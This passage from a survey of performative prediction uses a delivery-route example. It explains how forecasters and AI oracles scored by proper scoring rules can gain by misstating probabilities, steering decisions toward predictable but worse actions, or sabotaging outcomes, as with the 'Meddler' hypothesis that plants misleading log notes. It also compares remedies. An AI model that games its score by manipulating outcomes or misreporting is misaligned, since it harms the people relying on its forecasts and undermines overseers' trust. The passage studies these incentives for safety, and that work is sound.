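| 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.0441 | 0.2499 | 0.2940 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | 0.2378 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.0196 | 0.2244 | 0.2440 |

The announcement with the lowest loss is 0.675, although it is wrong by about five percentage points. If the forecaster starts at 0.60 and raises the announcement by *h*, the error grows to 0.7*h*, which adds 0.49*h*² to the loss. The actual chance also rises by 0.3*h*, which moves it further from one half and lowers the unpredictability term by about 0.06*h*. For small *h*, 0.06*h* is larger than 0.49*h*², so a slight exaggeration always lowers the loss. Any announcement between 0.60 and 0.75 gives a lower loss than the accurate one.

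The gain on route B is tiny, but it can be much larger when readers react more strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where the chance of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although a run on the bank is far more likely after the second. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes its actual chance 0.946. The best forecast under the log score is similar, at about 0.97.

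### What choosing a different score can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids the problem in every case. For any forecast *p*\* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a situation in which *p*\* is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They start with a situation in which the event's probability always equals the forecast announced. The expected score of announcing *p* is then *G*(*p*), where *G* is the score's convex curve. A strictly convex curve has no interior maximum, so some other forecast *p*′ scores better than *p*\*. They then change the situation so that the event's probability is slightly closer to *p*\* than the forecast is. This makes *p*\* the only fixed point, but it changes the expected scores so little that *p*′ still scores better.

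That construction gives the forecaster great influence, but much weaker influence is enough to make the fixed point suboptimal. For a yes-or-no event, the best forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*).

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or if *G* is flat at the forecast, as the Brier curve is at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the error is nonzero with probability one when a smooth influence function is drawn at random.

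The equation also limits the error. For the Brier score, the ratio *G*′/*G*″ is *p* − 0.5, so the error at 0.675 is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, as in the table. If the actual chance never moves by more than *L* times the change in the forecast, the error is at most *L*/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22*L* under the log score. On route B, the log score's best announcement is about 0.666, off by 0.046.

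For yes-or-no events, a suitable score can make the error arbitrarily small. If *G*′(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), the ratio is always 1/*K*. With *K* = 30, the best announcement on route B is 0.614 and the error is only 0.01. But this score penalizes a given misstatement about 150 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half, so a model trained with it might learn very little about chances near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has uneven penalties of this kind, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

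This remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For a given strength of influence, no proper score can rule out a certain minimum error, which is roughly proportional to the influence when the influence is weak. If the firm forecasts "early", "on time" and "late", it can't get arbitrarily close to honest forecasts just by choosing a better score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasters that maximize the Brier score. With two outcomes, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit as long as the influence was no stronger than *L* = 0.5. With five outcomes and randomly drawn linear influence, the forecast's Euclidean distance averaged 0.10 from the actual distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point across the 948 runs that finished. Inaccurate optimal forecasts were therefore common in these simulations, but real forecasts may influence outcomes much more weakly or less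 regularly.

### Auditing the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an expected penalty for dishonesty. The forecaster knows the chance the event would have without the forecast's influence, and an audit costs more on average the further the announcement is from that chance. In one of Chan's models, the actual chance is a weighted average of this original chance and the announcement. Route B fits the model with an original chance of 0.60 and a weight of 0.3 on the announcement. If the expected audit cost is *k* times the squared distance from 0.60, the best announcement under the Brier score is

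0.60 + 0.06/(0.8 + 2*k*).

This is 0.675 without audits, 0.621 with *k* = 1 and 0.603 with *k* = 10. Chan proves that no penalty of this kind makes the honest report exactly optimal under a strictly proper score, unless the original chance is 0, one half or 1. The proposed solution is to replace the score with a flat fee. The announcement then affects only the audit cost, so the honest report is optimal.

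It is hard for the auditor to detect how far a forecast is from a probability that the client doesn't know. Investigators can sometimes compare a public forecast with the forecaster's own documents, as Chan suggests for financial institutions. It is less clear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Chan's standard of honesty can also conflict with accuracy. In a second model, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks assured. If the original chance is 0.80 and the forecaster announces it, the actual chance falls to 0.692. The forecaster passes the audit, but the published figure is almost eleven percentage points too high.

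### Retraining and fixed points

An agent scored in this way won't necessarily exploit its influence. Suppose the firm announces 0.80, records results for long enough to measure the actual chance, announces what it measured, and repeats the process. Its announcements are 0.80, 0.66, 0.618 and 0.605, approaching 0.60. Each time, the firm treats the recorded outcomes as given and only tries to match them, so it never learns that 0.675 would score better.

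A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that the first one produced. With a strictly proper score and no restriction on the forecasts, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point of *f*. Under the Brier score, retraining converges to a unique stable forecast when the slope of *f* is always below 1.

Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the forecast in the direction that lowers the loss, can lead to either result. If the calculation holds the actual chance *q* constant, the expected loss changes at the rate 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero when the forecast is accurate. If it includes the forecast's effect on the chance, the rate on route B is 0.8*p* − 0.54, which is zero at *p* = 0.675. Treutlein and Hudson examine the first calculation in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop-gradient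 is an instruction to treat a quantity, here *q*, as constant when calculating the adjustment. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes also leaves out the forecast's effect, because the outcomes are already fixed when the adjustment is made.

Stability doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, retraining that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and retraining that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. An unlucky starting point can produce a bank run, even though the procedure isn't designed to cause one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the worst expected loss.

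There may also be no stable forecast. Suppose other drivers crowd onto B whenever the announced chance of it being on time is above one half, which makes it late, and B is on time otherwise. An agent that refits only to yesterday's result announces 0, then 1, then 0, and is completely wrong every day.

### Selection by realized score

The results change if the firm scores each forecaster only on outcomes that follow that forecaster's own announcements. The firm could announce 0.60 every day for one period and 0.675 every day for another, then keep the forecast with the lower average loss. With enough data, it would keep 0.675. But the difference in loss is only 0.00225, so the firm would need about 30,000 days with each forecast to detect it at two standard errors.

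Scoring both forecasts on the same days removes the advantage. If the firm announces 0.60, the expected loss is 0.2400 for 0.60 and 0.2456 for 0.675. If it announces 0.675, the expected losses are 0.2355 and 0.2378. The forecast of 0.60 has the lower expected loss in both cases, because both forecasts now benefit equally from the more predictable deliveries.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an early test of whether learning programs would exploit such effects. In the simplest experiment, a program predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If its prediction for one exceeded 0.5, the other had no noise at the next step. The program could therefore sacrifice accuracy now to make a later prediction easier.

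Learners almost never learned to do this under ordinary gradient training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the manipulation, especially when replacements were frequent. The loss had not changed, but the selection step kept learners that had made their own future easier.

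In a second experiment, a program chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its reward by 0.5 in that round but lowered it by 1 in the next. The designers wanted the program to consider only the immediate reward, which would mean always defecting. Ordinary training produced that behaviour, but population-based training often didn't. Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action, also failed in three of five runs, even though it involved no population and was set to ignore future rewards. The program usually repeated its last action, so its estimate for cooperating included rewards that earlier cooperation had earned.

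Krueger and colleagues tried to solve this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation benefited the next. Rotation reduced the behaviour to near its normal level in both experiments, except in some small populations with frequent replacement. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where articles changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, but also changed its audience faster. The researchers had built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can strengthen them.

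Later theory helps explain the difference between ordinary training and selection. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study learners with low regret, meaning their total loss is close to that of the best single model on the outcomes that actually occurred. They prove that the mixture of models such a learner has used is approximately stable, no matter how its predictions affect the world. Population-based training lacks this guarantee because it compares learners that were each scored on outcomes they had influenced themselves.

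On the road with no fixed point, an agent that refits to all past days, not just yesterday, announces values close to one half. B is on time on about half the days, and no constant forecast would have done better on that record. Farina and Perdomo point out that using mixtures also avoids having to find a single stable model, which can be intractable even when one exists. But a stable mixture may not be very informative. On this road, anyone who knew how drivers reacted could predict each day's result perfectly from the announcement.

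*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a related guarantee that a predictor is approximately stable under squared error if it remains calibrated, across a suitable collection of tests, on the data it produces.

### Making the world harder for rivals

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, has argued that Bayesian selection can encourage the opposite kind of manipulation. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. If a hypothesis makes the world easier for every hypothesis to predict, their relative weights don't change. A hypothesis gains weight by causing events to which it gave a higher probability than the others did.

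Suppose the hypotheses are programs that can write notes in a diagnostic log, which the firm's dispatchers read. Most of them give B a 0.80 chance every day. One of them, called Meddler here, gives the same forecast except on days when it writes a misleading note that makes the van late with probability 0.95. On those days it correctly forecasts a 0.95 chance of lateness, while its rivals still forecast 0.20. Meddler gains an average of

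0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.34 nats

on each such day. After three of them, its expected lead is about 4 nats, or more than 50 to 1. Demski compares this to a gene that makes its carriers give off a toxic gas which harms them slightly less than it harms others. The gene spreads even though every animal is worse off.

The argument requires a hypothesis that can affect events, though Meddler doesn't need to have desires. Models such as True, Pessimist and Optimist can't affect events because they are fixed probabilities. Demski thinks the same problem could arise without a diagnostic log if the predictions themselves affect events. But if the system announces a weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, a hypothesis with a small weight will have little influence at first.

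Meddler gains nothing over a rival that receives the note before forecasting and models its effect correctly, because that rival also gives lateness a probability of 0.95. The earlier limit on how far a false model can outscore the true one still holds if the true model has all the information its rivals use. The limit can fail if the true model has no access to Meddler's plans.

The damage to the system's predictions is limited if there is only one such hypothesis. A Bayesian mixture assigns any sequence of outcomes a probability of at least the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability the hypothesis assigned it. If Meddler starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's total log score can be at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, worse than Meddler's. Once Meddler dominates the mixture, the system predicts the sabotaged deliveries well. The main harm is that more parcels arrive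 late, which the log score doesn't measure. If many hypotheses sabotaged deliveries in different ways, predictions could suffer more, because there might be no single hypothesis that predicted well throughout.

Demski is more tentative about neural networks. Gradient descent usually adjusts one model instead of choosing among many, and if it ignores a route by which the model affects the world, the result may be aimless change. The argument might still apply if parts of a network compete like separate hypotheses, but that is speculative. The argument is stronger for systems that select among programs. In those systems, a shared log stops a program from gaining an advantage by making its own deliveries easier to predict, but the program can still gain one by surprising its rivals.

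### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have discussed similar cases in which the prediction is never announced. In 2013 Hilary Greaves examined epistemic decision theory, which treats forming a belief like choosing an action, with accuracy as the goal. In one of her cases, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every level of confidence is then a fixed point, but complete confidence in either success or failure gets the best expected Brier score.

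In another case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Other children, say ten, are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the others has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain the first child is not there, they all come out. Believing the first child is there gives her an expected total Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, because she can't tell whether the others will appear. If she instead denies that the child is there and expects the other ten, her total is only 1. In Krueger and colleagues' first experiment, one bad prediction could likewise make other predictions easier.

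Greaves compared several versions of epistemic decision theory, including a causal one, which credits a belief only for what it causes, and an evidential one, which also credits it for what it indicates. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that her examples of people knowingly adopting false beliefs involve several propositions. Their own results show that the same can happen with a single yes-or-no forecast.

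Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein replied that an action is supposed to change the world, while a belief is supposed to fit it. They therefore assess a belief by how well it fits the facts, without giving it credit for changing them. On this view, Emily should believe that the child is there. Performative stability is a similar test for forecasts, because it compares alternatives with the outcomes held fixed. This approach handles Emily's case better than the jumper's, where every level of confidence passes the test and it remains to be explained which one he should have.

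### Comparing the remedies

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, as if nobody will read its answer. The design occasionally hides the answer from users, and uses those occasions to make the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read it (*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, 2021). The firm could choose days at random, keep the forecasts from customers on those days, and score only those forecasts. An unread forecast can't affect that day's deliveries, so the usual guarantee for a strictly proper score holds again.

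Suppose half the customers wait at the door when they hear nothing. The chance on unread days is then 0.57, and that is the best forecast.

| Method | Announced chance | Actual chance once announced | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 |
| Stability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Scoring unread forecasts only | 0.57 | 0.591 | 0.021 |

Scoring only unread forecasts removes the reward for manipulation, but the published figure is slightly wrong on days when customers use it, because it predicts what would happen if they didn't. People often want this kind of prediction from a warning. A forecast of how many people will fall ill if nobody acts is useful even if publishing it prevents the illness. A customer deciding when to be at home would prefer the stable forecast, which remains accurate after customers respond to it.

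The unread days also have drawbacks. If the firm hides one forecast in ten, a comparison takes ten times as long, and the firm has no published forecast on those days. If the agent is rewarded for its total score over time, it may still gain from using today's published forecast to make a later unread day more predictable. For example, customers who have got used to waiting may keep waiting on unread days. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. This avoids losing real forecasts, but the result depends on how well that imagined world represents people who haven't read the answer.

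Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can transmit. This reduces manipulation but may not eliminate it, since a single number is enough to affect deliveries on route B. The firm could prevent forecasts from affecting deliveries by publishing them only afterwards, but then customers couldn't use them.

Stability keeps the forecasts usable and accurate. To aim for it, the firm can train on recorded outcomes and score all candidates on a shared log, rather than select them by the results of their own announcements. The firm still needs to check for multiple fixed points, because retraining may settle on a harmful one.

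Boeken and colleagues offer a way to score accuracy without rewarding predictability. They estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the loss. If the firm announces *p* on *n* days and B is on time on a share *c* of them, the Brier version is

(*c* − *p*)² − *c*(1 − *c*)/(*n* − 1).

On average this equals the squared error alone, which is 0 for an announcement of 0.60 and 0.0028 for 0.675. All three fixed points in the bank example have an expected loss of 0, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a run. The method needs at least two days with the same forecast and similar conditions, and in practice many more. Over 100 days, chance variation in the estimate is larger than the 0.0028 the method would have to detect on route B.

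Boeken and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts. A forecast of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which makes the forecast false. A forecaster can avoid this by giving one prediction with distancing and another without it. The firm could likewise announce a 0.72 chance if the customer waits and a 0.42 chance otherwise, and both figures would remain correct whatever the customer did. This works only if the forecast affects the delivery solely through the customer's decision to wait. A forecaster scored on the case that occurs also still has an incentive to get more customers to wait, because the best possible Brier score is 0.202 when the customer waits and 0.244 when they don't.

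## When a prediction decides which action is taken

Separate forecasts for each action stay correct whichever action is taken, but a forecaster can still use them to influence the choice. Suppose the firm hires a forecaster who knows both roads. Each morning the forecaster states the chance of an on-time delivery on A and on B, and the ordinary planner sends the van along the road that looks more profitable. The firm then pays the forecaster according to the log score of the forecast for that road, and nobody learns whether the van would have been on time on the other road.

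If the forecaster honestly reports 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, the van takes B and the forecaster's score averages −0.500. If the forecaster reports 0.30 for B instead, the van takes A, for which 0.95 is correct, and the score averages −0.199. The firm loses 0.65 per trip because of the lie and can't detect it from its records. Pessimist's error could already go undetected in this way without anyone intending it, but now the forecaster has a reason to introduce it.

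In a medical example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a predictor reports 90% without the care and an even higher figure with it, the hospital withholds the care and the 90% forecast proves accurate. The predictor's log score then averages −0.325, compared with −0.500 for an honest report that gets the patients treated. The false report scores better because deaths are more predictable without the care, even though more patients die.

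### Why a different score doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can solve this problem when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action with the best-looking forecast. No such score can make an honest report optimal and also make honesty strictly better than lying about the chosen action. A score is symmetric if swapping the labels "on time" and "late" in both the forecast and the record leaves it unchanged, as is true of the log and Brier scores.

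The idea of the proof is easiest to see when a good outcome is worth the same on either road, so the decision-maker takes the road with the higher stated chance. An honest forecaster's expected score is *G*(*q*), where *q* is the true chance on that road and *G* is the score's convex curve. If *G* were lower at the better road's chance than at the worse road's, the forecaster would gain by understating the better road's chance so that the decision-maker takes the worse road. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only if *G* never falls as *q* rises. But symmetry makes *G*(*q*) equal to *G*(1 − *q*), so *G* must be flat, and a flat curve gives no reward for accuracy. In Othman and Sandholm's own example the chances are 0.50 and 0.25, so the better action is also the less predictable one.

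An asymmetric score can escape the theorem by giving good outcomes higher scores. The firm could choose a score whose curve is the square of the expected earnings. On route B, the score would be 8*p* − 4*p*² for a punctual delivery and −4*p*² for a late one. The honest report then has an expected score of 1.60² = 2.56, and the false one has 0.95² = 0.90. However, the firm must know what each outcome is worth to write such a score. Hudson wants to keep symmetry because people find it very hard to specify everything they value to an AI system.

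Boeken and colleagues prove a wider result for decision-makers who may respond to forecasts in any way. For example, a dispatcher might take A only when the report gives A exactly 0.90. An honest forecast then leads the dispatcher to send the van along B and scores −0.500 on average, while a report of 0.90 for A averages −0.215, even though it is false for the road the van takes. The proof constructs such a decision rule for any ordinary score under which a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable action can beat a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. The log and Brier scores both meet this condition. The result also covers decision-makers who give every action some chance, so randomizing actions is not enough on its own to make honest forecasting score best.

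### Dividing the score by the action's chance

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011 that combines random trials with a change to the score. The decision-maker gives every action some chance, *D*(*a*), which may depend on the report. After taking action *a*, the decision-maker divides the forecaster's score by *D*(*a*). If *F*ₐ is the forecast for action *a* and *Q*ₐ the true distribution, the expected total is

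Σₐ *D*(*a*) × *S*(*F*ₐ, *Q*ₐ)/*D*(*a*) = Σₐ *S*(*F*ₐ, *Q*ₐ).

The chances of taking each action cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing them. Each term is an ordinary expected score, which is best when the forecast for that action is correct. The table applies this to the two routes, with 5% of trips going to the road that looks worse. All three reports assign 0.95 to A.

| Stated chance for B | Van's usual road | Log score, no trials | With 5% trials | With 5% trials and division |
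|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | B | −0.500 | −0.485 | −0.699 |
| 0.30 | A | −0.199 | −0.240 | −1.233 |
| 0.995 | B | −1.064 | −1.020 | −1.262 |

Only in the last column does the honest report come first.

The trials make the score much noisier. After an honest report, the van takes A on one trip in twenty, and the firm multiplies the score for that trip by 20. A single late delivery on A scores 20 × ln 0.05, or about −60. The score's standard deviation per trip is about 3.0, compared with 0.55 for an honest report without trials. A forecaster comparing the honest report with the 0.30 report would need about 450 trips with each for the honest report's advantage to reach two standard errors.

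The firm also loses 0.0325 per trip on average by sometimes taking a road it thinks is worse. Cutting the trials to 1% reduces that loss to 0.0065 but raises the standard deviation to 6.7.

Frongillo and Kash show that in every score that is proper for a given decision rule, the part that depends on the outcome is a slope of a convex function divided by the probability of taking the action. If that probability is zero, the slope must also be zero, because the forecaster's expected score can't depend on what would have happened if the action had been taken.

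Hudson objects that human decision-makers often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. For a machine-learning system, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data. Boeken and colleagues add that if the decision-maker has to estimate the probabilities, the guarantee holds only with an unbiased estimate, and it is unclear whether one exists.

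### Giving the forecaster a share of the earnings

If the firm can put a value on outcomes, it can avoid random trials by paying the forecaster what the van earns. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that an honest report is then optimal, because the forecaster earns the most when the van takes the best road. But, as with McCarthy's weatherman, reporting 0.995 for B earns the forecaster exactly as much as reporting 0.80.

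Boeken and colleagues remove this tie by adding a small, strictly proper score for the prediction about the road the van takes. With earnings measured as a share of the maximum, 2, B is worth 0.80 and A 0.475, a gap of 0.325. If the added score lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is below the gap, no gain in predictability can make up for choosing the worse road. With a weight of 0.3 on one minus the Brier score, the expected total is 1.052 for the honest report, 1.041 for Optimist's and 0.761 for Pessimist's.

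The firm needs to know in advance that the roads differ by at least some amount, though it needn't know which is better. The proof also assumes that the forecast affects deliveries only through the choice of road, and that no hidden factor influences both the choice and the deliveries. A dispatcher who looked at the sky before choosing would break the second assumption. The forecast for the road not chosen remains unchecked. Like the earlier mix of log score and earnings, the combined score isn't accuracy-preserving when every candidate is false.

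### Scoring only the error

The other solution from Boeken and colleagues uses the estimate of unpredictability from the previous section. The firm groups the trips by road, subtracts the correction for chance variation from the squared error on each road, and averages over all trips. An honest forecaster expects a score of zero on either road, so it gains nothing by steering the van to A.

Without random trials, though, the false report also has an expected loss of zero, because its only error is about B. If 5% of trips go to B, the false report's expected loss rises to 0.05 × 0.50² = 0.0125, and honest reporting is strictly better. This method doesn't multiply any score by 20, but it needs at least two trips on each road. With 5% random trials, a batch of 100 trips includes fewer than two trips to B about 4% of the time.

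The guarantee can fail when the forecaster doesn't know the true chances. Suppose the forecaster is sure about A but thinks B's chance is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.90 for the whole period. The best honest figure is 0.80, which will be off by 0.10 either way, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If the forecaster says 0.47 instead, the van usually takes A, where there is no error, and the expected loss is only 0.0059. The method therefore still rewards the forecaster for sending the van down a familiar road, although it no longer rewards sending it down a predictable one. Dividing by the action's chance of being taken avoids this problem, because the expected score then depends only on the forecaster's average probability for each road.

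### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids both random trials and payments based on earnings by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster receives their own score on the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so two forecasters' rewards sum to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the van to an easy road, because that makes the rival's forecast easier too.

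The decision-maker must also combine the forecasts suitably. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. If both forecasters say 0.30 for B, the van takes A and both score zero. Either could then send the van along B by switching to 0.80, gaining 0.534 nats per trip at the rival's expense. If B's payoff is only 1.1 and both overstate B at 0.995, the van wrongly takes B, but a forecaster who switches to 0.80 gains 0.563 nats. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, and that every equilibrium leads to the best action.

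Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if their client maximizes expected value. With three or more, the others' forecasts may outweigh that of the one who would gain from correcting them. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can give these incentives for every possible set of preferences only if it has this zero-sum form, so a training process is unlikely to produce these incentives by accident.

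The method can handle many actions by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and asking which group to keep, so a thousand routes take about ten comparisons. But it gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker won't take. The decision-maker can strengthen this incentive by randomizing among the actions they would accept if they knew the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' remedy, this never requires taking a disastrous action.

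These theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that B is on time with probability 0.90 on weekdays, and that one forecaster knows this while the other always says 0.80. If B pays 1.04, it is worth 0.936 on a weekday, slightly less than A. If both forecasters report honestly, the firm sends the van along A, where they tie. But if the better-informed forecaster says 0.915 for B, B looks slightly better than A, so the firm chooses B and that forecaster gains an expected lead of 0.035 nats. The firm loses little, but the forecaster has again changed the decision for the sake of the score.

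Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let each model learn how its predictions changed the decision. Models trained on an ordinary log score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving.

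In a second experiment, Hudson tried to remove manipulation that models had already learned. A zero-sum contest between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of it, and did so faster, than training that ignored the predictions' effect on decisions. These results show that the method can work with neural networks, but the environment was too small and artificial to show how it would perform on real decisions.

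### When the rivals only recommend actions

Competition works less well if the rivals name an action without giving probabilities. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something more that would improve decisions. In each period both name an action, but the public sees only the result of the decision-maker's choice. Each wants only to be judged the better informed.

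If the decision-maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, the public can find out which one knows more. In the two-action version of Babichenko's test, the decision-maker gains the value of the result when the two choices match and loses it when they differ. The public selects the decision-maker if the long-run average is at least zero. A decision-maker who knows no more than the adviser can at best break even, by choosing valuable actions less often so that the stakes are equal. A better-informed adviser can see when the stakes aren't equal and recommend against the action that is worth more than the decision-maker thinks.

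The test leads to bad decisions. Even if both sides know that one action yields 9 and the other 1, the decision-maker takes the better action only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that with two actions, no test based on average scores can always identify the better-informed side and also guarantee more than half of the attainable value, and a coin toss already achieves half. Other kinds of tests can do much better if the public accepts some chance of selecting the wrong side.

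If one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no test based on average scores can in general identify the better-informed side. When one action is safe, with a known result, and the other is risky, the public can still do so if the adviser speaks first. It cannot if the decision-maker speaks first, because an adviser who knows that a rejected project would have succeeded has no way to prove it.

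Hudson's forecasters can do better partly because they state probabilities for every action. Whichever action is chosen, its outcome tests both forecasters' predictions for it, whereas an adviser's recommendation is tested directly only when the decision-maker follows it.

### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

So far the forecasters have cared only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also benefits from particular decisions, such as a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will rent if rain looks likely. In this model the outcome is visible whatever the decision, so the firm would learn every day how B ran.

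Suppose the forecaster receives a private benefit worth 0.5 nats whenever the van takes A. Reporting 0.474 for B is enough to make the van take A and lowers the expected log score by only 0.225 nats, so the forecaster gains by lying. Boutilier's solution is to choose the payment so that the payment plus the private benefit is a proper score. Here the firm could pay the log score and deduct 0.5 whenever the van takes A.

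This requires knowing the private benefit. If the firm deducts only 0.4, the forecaster still gains 0.1 nats by sending the van along A. That isn't enough to make lying worthwhile when the true chance is 0.80, but it is enough for any chance between 0.475 and about 0.70. The firm could then lose up to about 0.44 per trip. Multiplying the log score by ten narrows the range to between 0.475 and about 0.55, and reduces the largest loss to about 0.14. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that the score needs to penalize errors heavily only near the points where the decision changes.

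### Forecasters who choose reports and models that don't

Othman and Sandholm, Hudson, Babichenko and Boutilier all study agents who choose what to say in order to do well. The models True, Pessimist and Optimist can't do this because they are fixed probabilities. But a selection process can have the same effect as a strategy. This happened when the firm scored each model only on its own van's trips and Pessimist beat True. Hudson lists such selection pressures among the ways a system could come to manipulate decisions without anyone training it to. In another, a model learns from historical data, which its predictions didn't influence, and later searches for the prediction with the best expected score.

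Scoring fixed models on a shared log removes this advantage, because the difference between two models' scores on the same trip is already a zero-sum score. Ordinary fitting to recorded outcomes is also safer. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of fitting produces correct forecasts if the log includes every action, the forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of action, the model can represent the truth, and the data are unlimited. Further rounds leave those forecasts unchanged.

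Babichenko's tests assume rivals who are trying to win, so they don't apply to fixed models. But Babichenko notes that if both sides take the action they think best, no one can tell from the records whether following the adviser would have led to better results.

Dividing by the probability of the action taken can help even when no candidate is strategic. In the earlier comparison between Pessimist and the model that was right about B but gave A only 0.60, the division makes each road count equally however often the van takes it. The second model then averages −1.031 and Pessimist −1.233 under any policy that gives both roads some chance. The firm can still give one road more weight, but it then sets the weights explicitly instead of letting the planner's route choices determine them.

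## When some outcomes or parts of the model are never scored

Dividing by the chance of an action corrects for roads the van seldom takes, but only if the firm learns how each trip ended. Suppose the vans' trackers fail on a quarter of B trips, regardless of the outcome, and the firm's software logs every such trip as late. B is on time on 80% of trips, but the log shows only 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. A model that gives B a 0.60 chance of being on time then gets the best score under every strictly proper scoring rule. With that model the planner still chooses B at the current payment of 2, but at payments between about 1.19 and 1.58 it would wrongly choose A. Leaving out the trips with failed trackers recovers the correct chance, 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

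This works only because the trackers fail equally often on punctual and late trips. Suppose drivers file their own reports, and 10% of the reports on punctual trips and 60% of the reports on late trips never reach the firm. Out of 100 trips, the log then contains 72 punctual and 8 late, and 20 are missing. B is on time in 90% of the logged trips. On these trips, Optimist has an expected Brier score of 0.099 and True has 0.100, so with enough data the firm would choose Optimist. Counting the missing trips as late also fails, because the best forecast is then 0.72 rather than the true 0.8.

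If the firm knew how often each kind of report goes missing, it could divide each surviving score by the chance that the report survived (0.9 or 0.4), but the log doesn't contain those rates. The 20 missing trips could all have been late or all punctual, so B's true chance could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. That range is narrow enough for the ordinary planner, which takes B at any chance above 0.475, but not for the planner with the 0.9 floor. To narrow it, the firm could phone customers from a random sample of the missing trips.

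### Tasks that stop before the outcome is known

Outcomes also go missing when an agent runs out of time. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider language-model agents that report their chance of success at every step of a task. They score each report against the final outcome with a strictly proper rule and sum the scores with positive weights fixed in advance. If every task runs to the end, the best report at each step is the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far.

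Many tests stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, and a common shortcut is to count unfinished tasks as failures. Raghu and colleagues prove that the score then rewards forecasting the chance that a task will succeed within the limit, rather than the chance that it will ever succeed. This is the same error as logging lost trips as late, and it disappears only if no unfinished task would have succeeded.

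Their correction replaces the missing outcome with the chance of success at the moment the task stopped. If that chance is *q*, an earlier forecast *p* receives

*q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0),

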